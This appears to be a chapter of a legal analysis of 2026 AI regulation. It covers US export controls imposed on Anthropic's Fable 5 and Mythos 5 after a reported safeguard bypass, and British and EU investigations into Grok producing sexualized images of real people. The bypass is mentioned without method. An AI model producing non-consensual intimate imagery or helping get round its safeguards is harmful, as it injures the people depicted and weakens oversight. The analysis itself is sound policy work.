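The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could exploit the model's hacking abilities. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

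Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had never refused to fix a problem, and that officials had asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported lifting the restrictions. Anthropic later trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

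At a House hearing in July, a member asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and not on a phone call. Commerce has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't tell which side was right about the danger. A serious danger would help justify requiring a licence, but it would not make using a model an export.

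### The two grounds in the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce power over goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Part 734*, the regulations cover all items in the United States and all American items anywhere, apart from listed exclusions. Most of these items need no licence for most destinations. Exporters need one if another part of the regulations requires it, for instance because the item is on BIS's control list or because of who will use it.

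An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a requirement on one company without first issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a broader public rule. The Anthropic letter was also an is-informed letter, but it covered a product with hundreds of millions of users and applied to every foreign person.

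Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

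The military intelligence provision fits the government's stated fear but not the breadth of the order, which also covers people with no ties to Chinese intelligence, such as a nurse in Portugal. The government's best answer is that an intelligence service could divert access from anywhere, for example by opening an account through a front company in Lisbon. This could justify a restriction that covers many countries. It is harder to see how it justifies locking out Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company can identify. Lutnick dropped that part of the order for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

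The emerging technology provision has no such list of countries. Its interim controls include informing a person that a licence is required, so Commerce probably did not need a public rule to act quickly. But Commerce had never used this power before, according to an expert cited by Reuters. Under the act, several agencies identify emerging technologies together. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had gone through the required interagency review and public notice and, if not, why it thought it could skip them.

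Kessler answered that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't require one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about letters under section 744.22. His answer is incomplete for the emerging technology power, which depends on someone first having properly identified the technology.

### What counts as an export

Both grounds apply only if there is an export or a transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* gives two relevant definitions of an export. The first is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. The second is the release or transfer of technology or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

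Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that a computer runs. Citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as many refugees, are not foreign persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* notes that many deemed export licences concern scientific research. Typically, a laboratory wants to show controlled designs to a visiting scientist.

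Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a person releases technology by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that "reveals" the technology, or by exchanging the technology in speech or writing. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The 2018 act uses "necessary", while the regulations use "required", which they define narrowly as the part of the information peculiarly responsible for what makes an item controlled.

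### The weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers them the clearest fit for export controls, because they are "the actual technology item itself". If Anthropic sent the weights to a data center abroad, they would physically leave the country, and if a foreign engineer downloaded them in San Francisco, that would probably be a deemed export.

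A company might argue that weights resemble object code, since a computer runs them and people can't read them. The deemed export rule would then not cover them, though the rule on shipments abroad still would. The argument has some merit, but weights also contain the results of training, which a competitor or an intelligence service would want to steal. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which is otherwise skeptical of the government, accepts that direct access to weights is probably a release of technology.

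Controlling the weights would not have achieved what Commerce wanted, however, because ordinary users never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that the rule would mainly have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

### The answers

Rozenshtein also considers a theory that would apply to users. A model's answer is information that the user clearly receives. If the answer contains what somebody needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain software for cyberattacks, the answer itself could be controlled technology. The government would then not have to prove that anybody received the model.

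This is the most promising argument for jurisdiction over dangerous uses. If an Anthropic employee emailed unpublished instructions for building a controlled weapon to someone abroad, export law would clearly apply. It would be odd if the law stopped applying because the company's software wrote the instructions.

But the theory covers only answers with controlled content. A recipe isn't controlled technology, and neither is most help with programming. The regulations also exclude published information, so an answer that repeats a public description of a software flaw would usually be outside them. If Anthropic was right that the reported flaws were already public, this exclusion would cover at least some of the answers that started the dispute.

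To extend the theory to a complete ban on foreign use, Commerce would need to argue that Anthropic could not separate the dangerous answers from the harmless ones. Rozenshtein calls this a "prophylactic" justification. It depends on how well the company's filters work, which the two sides disputed.

Lutnick's letter doesn't make this argument. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name, but did not mention individual outputs or specify which controlled items the models could help someone build. The essay adds that a ban on access would at most prevent the potential release of technology, because the models' future answers do not exist yet.

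### Access to the running model

Lutnick's order applied to ordinary users only if access to the model counted as an export. For years, BIS had taken the view that remote access did not. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as the user received no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

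Using Fable 5 is much like using an online accounting program. The user sends a request and gets a response, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, also distinguished technology that an inspection reveals from technology that a person merely could have reached. The Harvard Law Review essay quotes the bureau's explanation that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release.

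The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy can acquire many of the original's abilities without its maker ever seeing the original's weights. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this. If access lets a rival rebuild much of the model, access looks more like receiving the technology than renting a program.

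The Harvard essay answers with the exclusion for object code. Programmers can reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, distillation shouldn't count either. The comparison works well for deemed exports but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export of software. For those users, the government's problem is the word "actual," because only the model's answers leave the country.

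Distillation also supports a narrower rule than the one Commerce imposed. It takes a great many questions, so Commerce could plausibly treat a laboratory that sends millions differently from a student who sends five. Commerce would still have to explain which technology the laboratory received, but the explanation would at least match the facts.

The exception for published software offers Anthropic another defense, which the Harvard essay calls a "plausible out". The regulations don't cover published software, and Fable 5 was open to the public. But Anthropic offered the public a service and did not release the software. That distinction also creates a problem for the government. If using Fable 5 means receiving the model, Anthropic had arguably given the model to the whole public on 9 June. If it doesn't, there was no export. Commerce could reply that software counts as published only if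 people may pass it on freely, which Anthropic's customers could not do with the model. The exception would not help with Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

Rozenshtein thought the government had a "facially plausible" legal framework, though he found it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. The Harvard essay calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess what Commerce was relying on. The published text weakened the government's position because it targeted the models themselves and left out the theory about outputs, which could have supported part of the argument.

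### One letter, five transactions

Suppose Commerce sent the same letter to the company behind Pip, the invented chatbot. The result would depend on what each recipient actually got.

| Transaction | What the recipient gets | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| The company copies Pip's weights to its data center in Ireland | The complete model | Yes |
| An Indian engineer on a work visa downloads the weights in San Francisco | The complete model | Probably a deemed export to India |
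| A French student in Boston asks Pip to shorten an essay | A shorter essay | Probably not |
| A user in Toronto gets working attack code that nobody has published | The code, but not Pip | Possibly an export of the code, if it is controlled technology |
| A foreign laboratory trains its own model on ten million of Pip's answers | Some of Pip's abilities, but not its weights | Unsettled |

Users like the student are by far the largest group, and the letter is hardest to defend when applied to them. If she became a permanent resident the following week, she could use Pip freely from the same desk, even though her essays would pose the same risk.

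### What Congress and Commerce had done before

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreign persons' remote access to items covered by the export regulations. Mayer Brown reads it as a judgment that BIS lacked this authority, and Rozenshtein likewise connects it to the traditional treatment of cloud software. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

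A bill that has passed one chamber is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2018. Members may have wanted to remove doubt about a power that already existed, and Justice Kagan's objection to relying on failed bills also applies to pending ones. The order of earlier events is stronger evidence, because BIS issued its cloud opinions and its 2016 definitions before Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, and Congress could have overridden them then but did not. The Supreme Court relied on a similar sequence in the tobacco case. But the FDA had repeatedly told Congress about its position on tobacco, while probably few legislators have read an advisory opinion on cloud computing.

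The other precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which put certain model weights on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that he found it interesting that the administration was not enforcing the existing controls on models but had introduced these new ones.

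The 2025 rule suggests that Commerce thought the 2018 act allowed it to control weights, and abandoning the rule did not remove that power. But the rule listed weights, not access to a model, so it is not a precedent for the June letter. The administration had also given up an existing legal category that would have fit the strongest version of its claim.

Commerce could have used a more regular procedure. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control, in the category for items awaiting permanent classification, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. This would answer the complaint that Commerce singled out one company. It would not settle whether access is an export, so BIS would also have to change its definition of release. BIS has some room to adopt a broader definition if it fits the statute, because the current regulations show how far BIS has used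 its authority but don't define the limits of that authority.

Another possible source of power is the emergency economic powers act that the Supreme Court read narrowly in the tariff case. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia under that act already cover some cloud services, so the act may reach services that the export regulations don't. But Commerce can't simply read the act's broader word "transaction" into its own export statute. The Harvard essay also notes that the act bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers, and that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

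### Who can challenge the letter

Lutnick's letter, like the one in the brake-light case, came from a senior official, named a product and threatened penalties. But the sellers in that case sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the U.S. Code exempts functions under the export statute from that act's main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. According to the National Academies, the Export Administration Act of 1979 already had such an exemption, and was the only major export control statute of its time that did.

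Courts can still generally hear constitutional claims, such as an argument that the government has restricted speech. They can also stop an official who clearly exceeds the authority a statute grants, even when the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply, but they rarely do. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared that kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass. A challenger might also argue that the major questions doctrine requires clearer authorization from Congress, although the Court has not settled how that doctrine applies to national security.

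A company could also ignore the letter and defend itself when the government sought a penalty. It would get a hearing before BIS could impose a civil fine, and in a criminal trial it could argue that it had exported nothing. Few executives would do this, since a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

A court that reached the question would not have to accept Commerce's reading of the statute. But Commerce's own regulations also define export and release, and judges still sometimes defer to an agency's interpretation of its own ambiguous rules. They are less likely to defer if a new reading takes companies by surprise, and companies could show surprise fairly easily by pointing to the cloud opinions.

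Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, challenged the claim on 23 June by suing in the federal trial court in Washington. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion asked the court to set the order aside, said it would seek a preliminary injunction, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

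In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, Legion alleged that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That last claim would have run into the exemption. The government might also have argued that Legion's complaint was with Anthropic, which chose to shut the models down for everyone. That argument would have been weak with respect to Legion's Canadian developers, because the letter itself would have cut them off even if Anthropic had kept serving Americans.

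No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Had Legion continued, the government could have asked the court to dismiss the case as moot. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed a dispute over arms export licences as moot after the State Department ended its policy of refusing a company's applications. Legion could have replied that its case was not moot because Lutnick had expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls.

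Anthropic had the most direct interest in suing but negotiated instead. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation, and Commerce did lift the controls after 18 days. A preliminary injunction might have taken as long and been less likely to succeed. Anthropic was also already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and it would need the government's goodwill for its next models.

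Anthropic's own position on regulation would also have complicated a lawsuit. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic objected to the lack of a fair and transparent statutory process, not to the power itself.

This choice was sensible for Anthropic, but it left Commerce's claim untested. An agency may never have to defend its jurisdiction if it can impose a restriction overnight and lift it before a judge rules, and individual companies have good reasons to settle.

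### The power as a threat

If access is an export, the same reasoning applies to many companies besides Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI through the cloud could need licences for foreign customers and foreign staff, especially if its product finds software vulnerabilities. The firm also offers a narrower reading, in which Commerce meant only to deal with these models' hacking abilities. The four House members asked whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because is-informed letters are private.

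On 26 June, the day of the partial release, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". There is no public sign that OpenAI received an is-informed letter, but it could see what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate with Executive Order 14409's voluntary review of new models. Kessler replied that developers tempted to skip the review have now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. A company that believes him has a strong reason to take part in the review, whether or not a court would uphold the restrictions.

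*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that export controls were an appropriate way to deal with AI companies that do not cooperate, and cited Anthropic as proof that the government would act. He compared the controls to past limits on exporting encryption. But neither provision that Lutnick cited makes cooperation with the government the legal test. Section 744.22 requires an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and section 4817 requires an emerging technology that is essential to national security. If Commerce sent such a letter to punish a company for not cooperating, Michael's remarks would be useful evidence for the company.

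## Grok in Britain and the European Union: one model, several regulators

Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. Many did this on X, the social network in the same corporate group, where Grok has an account and can reply publicly to users' posts. Between 12 January and 17 February, four regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

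Legislators drafted all the laws involved before chatbots were widely used, so each regulator had to connect Grok to something its own law covers.

| Regulator | Law | What gives it authority | Company under investigation | Opened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (Britain) | Online Safety Act | The kind of service: users sharing content, search, or pornography | X's Irish company | 12 January |
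| European Commission | Digital Services Act | The kind of service, and at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | X | 26 January |
| Information Commissioner's Office (Britain) | UK data protection law | Use of personal data by a company that is based in Britain or serves people there | X's Irish company and xAI | 3 February |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | EU data protection law | Use of personal data by a company whose main EU base is in Ireland | X's Irish company | 17 February |

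### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecommunications and online safety in Britain, contacted X about the images on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. Its authority over X was never in much doubt, because the Online Safety Act 2023 covers any "user-to-user service" with links to Britain. The term means a service on which one user can come across content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared.

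Such a service must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the worst kinds, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. It must also take illegal content down swiftly once it knows about it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists these duties, which concern X's systems. Finding illegal images on X would therefore not be enough to prove a breach, and Ofcom does not have to show that anyone at X wanted the images there.

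X might argue that Grok, not a user, published the images that the Grok account posted. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that AI-generated content counts as user-generated content when users share it on a user-to-user service. That clearly covers a person who reposts an image. The case is slightly harder when Grok posts an image in reply to a request, but X's argument still looks weak because a user asked for the image and other users can see it.

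Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. In February it also announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content, setting aside its questions about X's duties to children without making findings. It had discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. This problem had little to do with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision, which has to come before any fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

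### Grok on its own

xAI also offers Grok through a separate website and app. The same model can produce the same image there, but on 3 February Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the stand-alone service.

The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot in three situations. If users can share its output with other users, the duties on illegal content apply to what they share. If it searches more than one website or database, the duties for search services apply to what people find through the search. If it can generate pornographic images, video or audio, its provider must use highly effective age checks to keep children out. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act.

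Even a chatbot within the Act is only partly covered. Suppose the company behind Pip, the invented chatbot from earlier sections, offers an image generator in Britain under the law as of January 2026.

| What Pip can do | What the Act covers |
|---|---|
| Make images that only the person who asked can see, with no search and no pornography | Nothing |
| Let users post their images to a gallery that other users can browse | The images that users can share |
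| Search the web before answering | What users encounter in or through the search results, but generally not an image Pip makes without searching |
| Generate pornographic images in a private chat | Access by children, through age checks |

The age-check rule shows how badly the Act fitted the scandal. If a man privately asked a stand-alone chatbot for a pornographic image of a female colleague, the provider's duty was to check that he was an adult. The rule was meant to keep children from seeing pornography and did not protect the woman in the picture. The criminal law already banned sharing such images and, from 6 February, also banned creating or requesting them. But a user's offence does not give Ofcom authority over the company that supplied the tool.

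Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI's compliance with the age-check rule, and it kept asking the company about the risks of its service.

Ofcom declined to stretch the Act by, for instance, treating a chatbot's ability to search as enough to bring all its output within the rules. It said that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament. It had described the same gap on 18 December 2025, shortly before the scandal. Its restraint probably helped get the law changed, because ministers could not claim that Ofcom was failing to use a power it already had.

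### What Parliament and ministers have changed

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, one of two relevant laws Parliament passed on 29 April 2026, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit certain serious offences. It defines an AI service as an internet service any part of which can generate AI content, whether or not it involves search or sharing. Ministers can apply the existing illegal-content duties, or similar ones, to AI services, and can let Ofcom demand information from AI companies and fine them. They can also set different rules for different kinds of AI service and include foreign services that have links with Britain.

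British lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, because it lets ministers amend an Act of Parliament. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* drew attention to its breadth while the bill was before Parliament, since ministers can amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act. But ministers can use the power only for the stated purposes, may not change the Act's definition of harm, and need both Houses of Parliament to approve the regulations. Parliament also expressly authorized this expansion, which is what American courts look for under the major questions doctrine.

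The power does not itself place any duty on a chatbot company. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes it as groundwork. Under the same Act, platforms and search services will have 48 hours to deal with a reported intimate image, and making or supplying a tool designed to produce fake intimate images or child sexual abuse material becomes a crime. The offences apply to companies as well as individuals, but they would be easier to prove against a specialized "nudification" app than against a general model that users misuse.

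On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation, running until 26 January 2027, on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers asked only how to close the gap, and proposed a new category of AI services that Ofcom would regulate. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the proposals also cover image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. Until they take effect, Ofcom's authority over stand-alone Grok remains much as it was in January 2026.

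The new rules will cover only illegal content. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) warns that a chatbot can also produce dangerous material that is legal, such as encouragement to self-harm or suicide, but the government lists content that encourages suicide among the illegal content it wants to tackle. Both descriptions can be right. Encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is a crime in England if the person intends it to have that effect, but a chatbot has no intent that a court would recognize. The regulations will therefore have to specify whose intent counts or replace the intent requirement. Parliament seems to have foreseen this difficulty, because it allowed ministers to amend the Online Safety Act's provisions on bots and automated tools.

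The second April law, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, gives ministers a different power to deal with legal but harmful conversations. They can restrict children's access to specified internet services or features. This would protect a 14-year-old from an unsuitable companion chatbot, but not an adult in a crisis, because the power covers only children.

### The European Commission and the size of X

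The EU's Digital Services Act regulates companies that carry or store information for their users. National authorities supervise most of these companies, usually those of the country where the company is based, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, takes the lead on the largest services. The Commission designates an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It designated X, then called Twitter, in April 2023.

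A very large platform must assess the systemic risks its service creates and take reasonable measures against them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, to children and to victims of gender-based violence. The platform must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks before launching it. On 26 January the Commission opened proceedings on whether X had done this before building Grok's functions into the network. If X launched them without a proper assessment, the Commission could find a breach without deciding whether any particular image was illegal. It can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

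Stand-alone Grok is also hard to fit into the Digital Services Act, partly because of its size and partly because it does not clearly match the Act's categories of service. The Act defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by its users, and a platform as a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public. A private chatbot writes its own answers and shows them to one person. It might still count as a search engine if it searches the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, far above the threshold, but the number of users matters only once a service fits one of those categories.

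The British and EU platform laws have much the same gap in their coverage of chatbots. Their drafters expected harmful content to come from other users, but a chatbot's maker supplies the content itself.

### Two data protection cases

Data protection law applies when an organization processes information about an identifiable living person, whether or not its service is a platform. A photograph of a woman whom others can recognize is personal data, and so is a version that Grok has altered to undress her.

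Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is investigating whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful altered images. The investigation covers Grok's development as well as its use. British data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain, so the ICO can examine stand-alone Grok, which Ofcom largely could not.

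When a data protection case crosses borders within the EU, the authority in the country where the company has its main European base normally leads it. X has that base in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads. Other national authorities can object to its draft decision, and a board of all the authorities settles disagreements. Ireland's inquiry concerns whether X processed personal data lawfully, designed its service to protect that data, and carried out the impact assessment that the law requires for high-risk processing. The maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

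If a company had no base in the EU, each national authority could act on its own, and the company might face many separate cases. Britain is no longer part of this system because it left the EU, so the ICO and the Irish commission can both investigate the same Irish company over the same images.

Data protection law is a poor substitute for content rules in some cases. If Grok generated an abusive image of a child who does not exist, the image might contain nobody's personal data, although possessing it would be a crime in Britain. The ICO could perhaps look at the photographs used in training, but that would regulate the image only indirectly.

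### How the EU AI Act assigns supervision

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a written rule on who supervises a model. It distinguishes models from the systems that companies build with them.

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Grok's underlying model is a general-purpose model, while the Grok app, with its interface and filters, is an AI system. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

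Under the EU's AI Act, every maker of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test and secure them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

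A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Suppose Pip's model has 200 billion parameters and its developers train it on 10 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the threshold, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. Training on half the data would take 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The Commission could still designate the smaller model because of its abilities or reach, and the company could try to show that the larger one does not pose systemic risks. These options partly address the complaint that compute is a crude measure of danger.

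Supervision follows the same division. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, including "high-risk" ones, such as those that screen job applicants. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

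This division works less well when one company makes both the model and the product, because it is hard to separate the model's faults from the product's. The Act therefore gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems. If Pip's company sells the Pip chatbot, the AI Office can examine the chatbot as well as the model, but a national authority examines a tutoring app that another company builds on the same model.

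### A model inside a medical device

Suppose a German manufacturer licenses Pip's model and builds software that checks photographs of moles for signs of cancer. Under EU law, as under American law, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose, and this software counts as one. Because its risk class requires an outside assessment before sale, it is also a high-risk AI system under the AI Act.

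| Matter | Main law | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| The model's documentation and systemic risks | AI Act, rules on models | AI Office |
| Whether the mole reader is safe and accurate enough to sell | Medical Device Regulation; later also the AI Act's high-risk rules | A notified body, which is a private testing organization that a government has authorized |
| Faults after it goes on sale | The same two laws | The national authority for medical devices |
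| Patients' photographs | EU data protection law | A data protection authority |

If Pip's company updates the model and the mole reader begins to miss cancers in patients with dark skin, the medical device authority can order the manufacturer to correct the software or take it off the market. The authority has no direct power over the model, but it can ask the AI Office for help getting information about the update.

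The AI Office may have little reason to act against Pip's company. A general-purpose model can be bad at reading moles without breaking any rule on models, if the company has documented the model's limits. The manufacturer chose to use the model for diagnosis and remains responsible for the result. Even if the manufacturer had fine-tuned the model slightly, it would not normally be responsible for the model as well. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change used more than a third of the original training compute.

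The FDA's discussion paper would put a similar burden on the device maker. Its master file for model developers would be voluntary, however, while the EU requires developers to inform the companies that build on their models. A European device maker therefore has a stronger claim to information about the model's known limits, although the AI Act doesn't entitle it to everything a notified body might want to see.

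### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the standards companies needed for compliance were late and many governments had not appointed their authorities on time. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI part in May 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, the German mole reader has to satisfy medical device law but not the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

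The Omnibus also moved power from national authorities to the Commission, whose AI Office becomes the main supervisor of AI systems whose maker also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including law enforcement, border control and finance.

Regulated products also stay with their existing authorities. If Pip's company itself sold the mole reader, the national medical device authority would still supervise it, even though the same company made the model. The exception is sensible because that authority knows how to judge a diagnostic product. But the company would then answer to the AI Office for the general chatbot and to a medical device authority for the mole reader.

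The change makes the Commission responsible for most supervision of Grok. It already supervised X under the Digital Services Act and Grok's model under the AI Act, and it now also leads supervision of the Grok system, whether people use it inside X or separately.

EU legislators responded to the scandal by adding a ban to the AI Act. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. This gives the EU a rule for stand-alone Grok before Britain has one. Regulators cannot use the ban to punish what happened in January, and its effect on general chatbots will depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

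The rules on general-purpose models kept their original timetable. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, so the Commission cannot yet apply the rules to every model on the market. It has also said it will start by cooperating with companies, especially those that follow its voluntary code of practice. xAI agreed to follow the code's chapter on safety and security but not its chapters on transparency and copyright.

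Those powers might have been of limited use against the Grok images anyway. The code lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Sexualized images are not among them, so a company could comply with that part of the code and still release an image generator that undresses people, which is a good argument for a separate ban.

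### Duplicated duties

A company in X's position may have to assess the risks of one feature four times. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires an assessment of systemic risks, data protection law requires an assessment of risks to the people whose data the company uses, and the AI Act requires the maker of a powerful model to assess that model. In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires an assessment of risks from illegal content. Much of the evidence, such as how often the filters fail and how quickly moderators respond, will be the same. Businesses reasonably complain that repeating this work takes up engineers' and lawyers' time and doesn't always make anybody safer.

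The EU has tried to limit overlap between its rules. The AI Act's introductory text presumes that a model built into a very large platform meets the corresponding AI Act duties if the platform follows the Digital Services Act's risk rules, unless a significant risk appears that those rules do not cover. Medical device makers can combine their AI Act paperwork with their medical device paperwork. In December 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to most medical devices. That would remove duplicate rules, but medical device law would then need to deal adequately with problems specific to AI, such as unrepresentative training data.

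Overlapping cases can also lead to several fines. The EU's Court of Justice held in *bpost* (2022) that two authorities may punish a company for the same conduct if their laws pursue different aims, the rules make double punishment foreseeable, and the authorities coordinate so that the total penalty is proportionate. The Commission and the Irish regulator could probably meet this test, since the Commission enforces a platform's duty to control systemic risks, while the Irish regulator protects a person's right to control the use of her photograph. The test would be harder to meet if both fined X essentially for failing to write an assessment before launching Grok's image functions.

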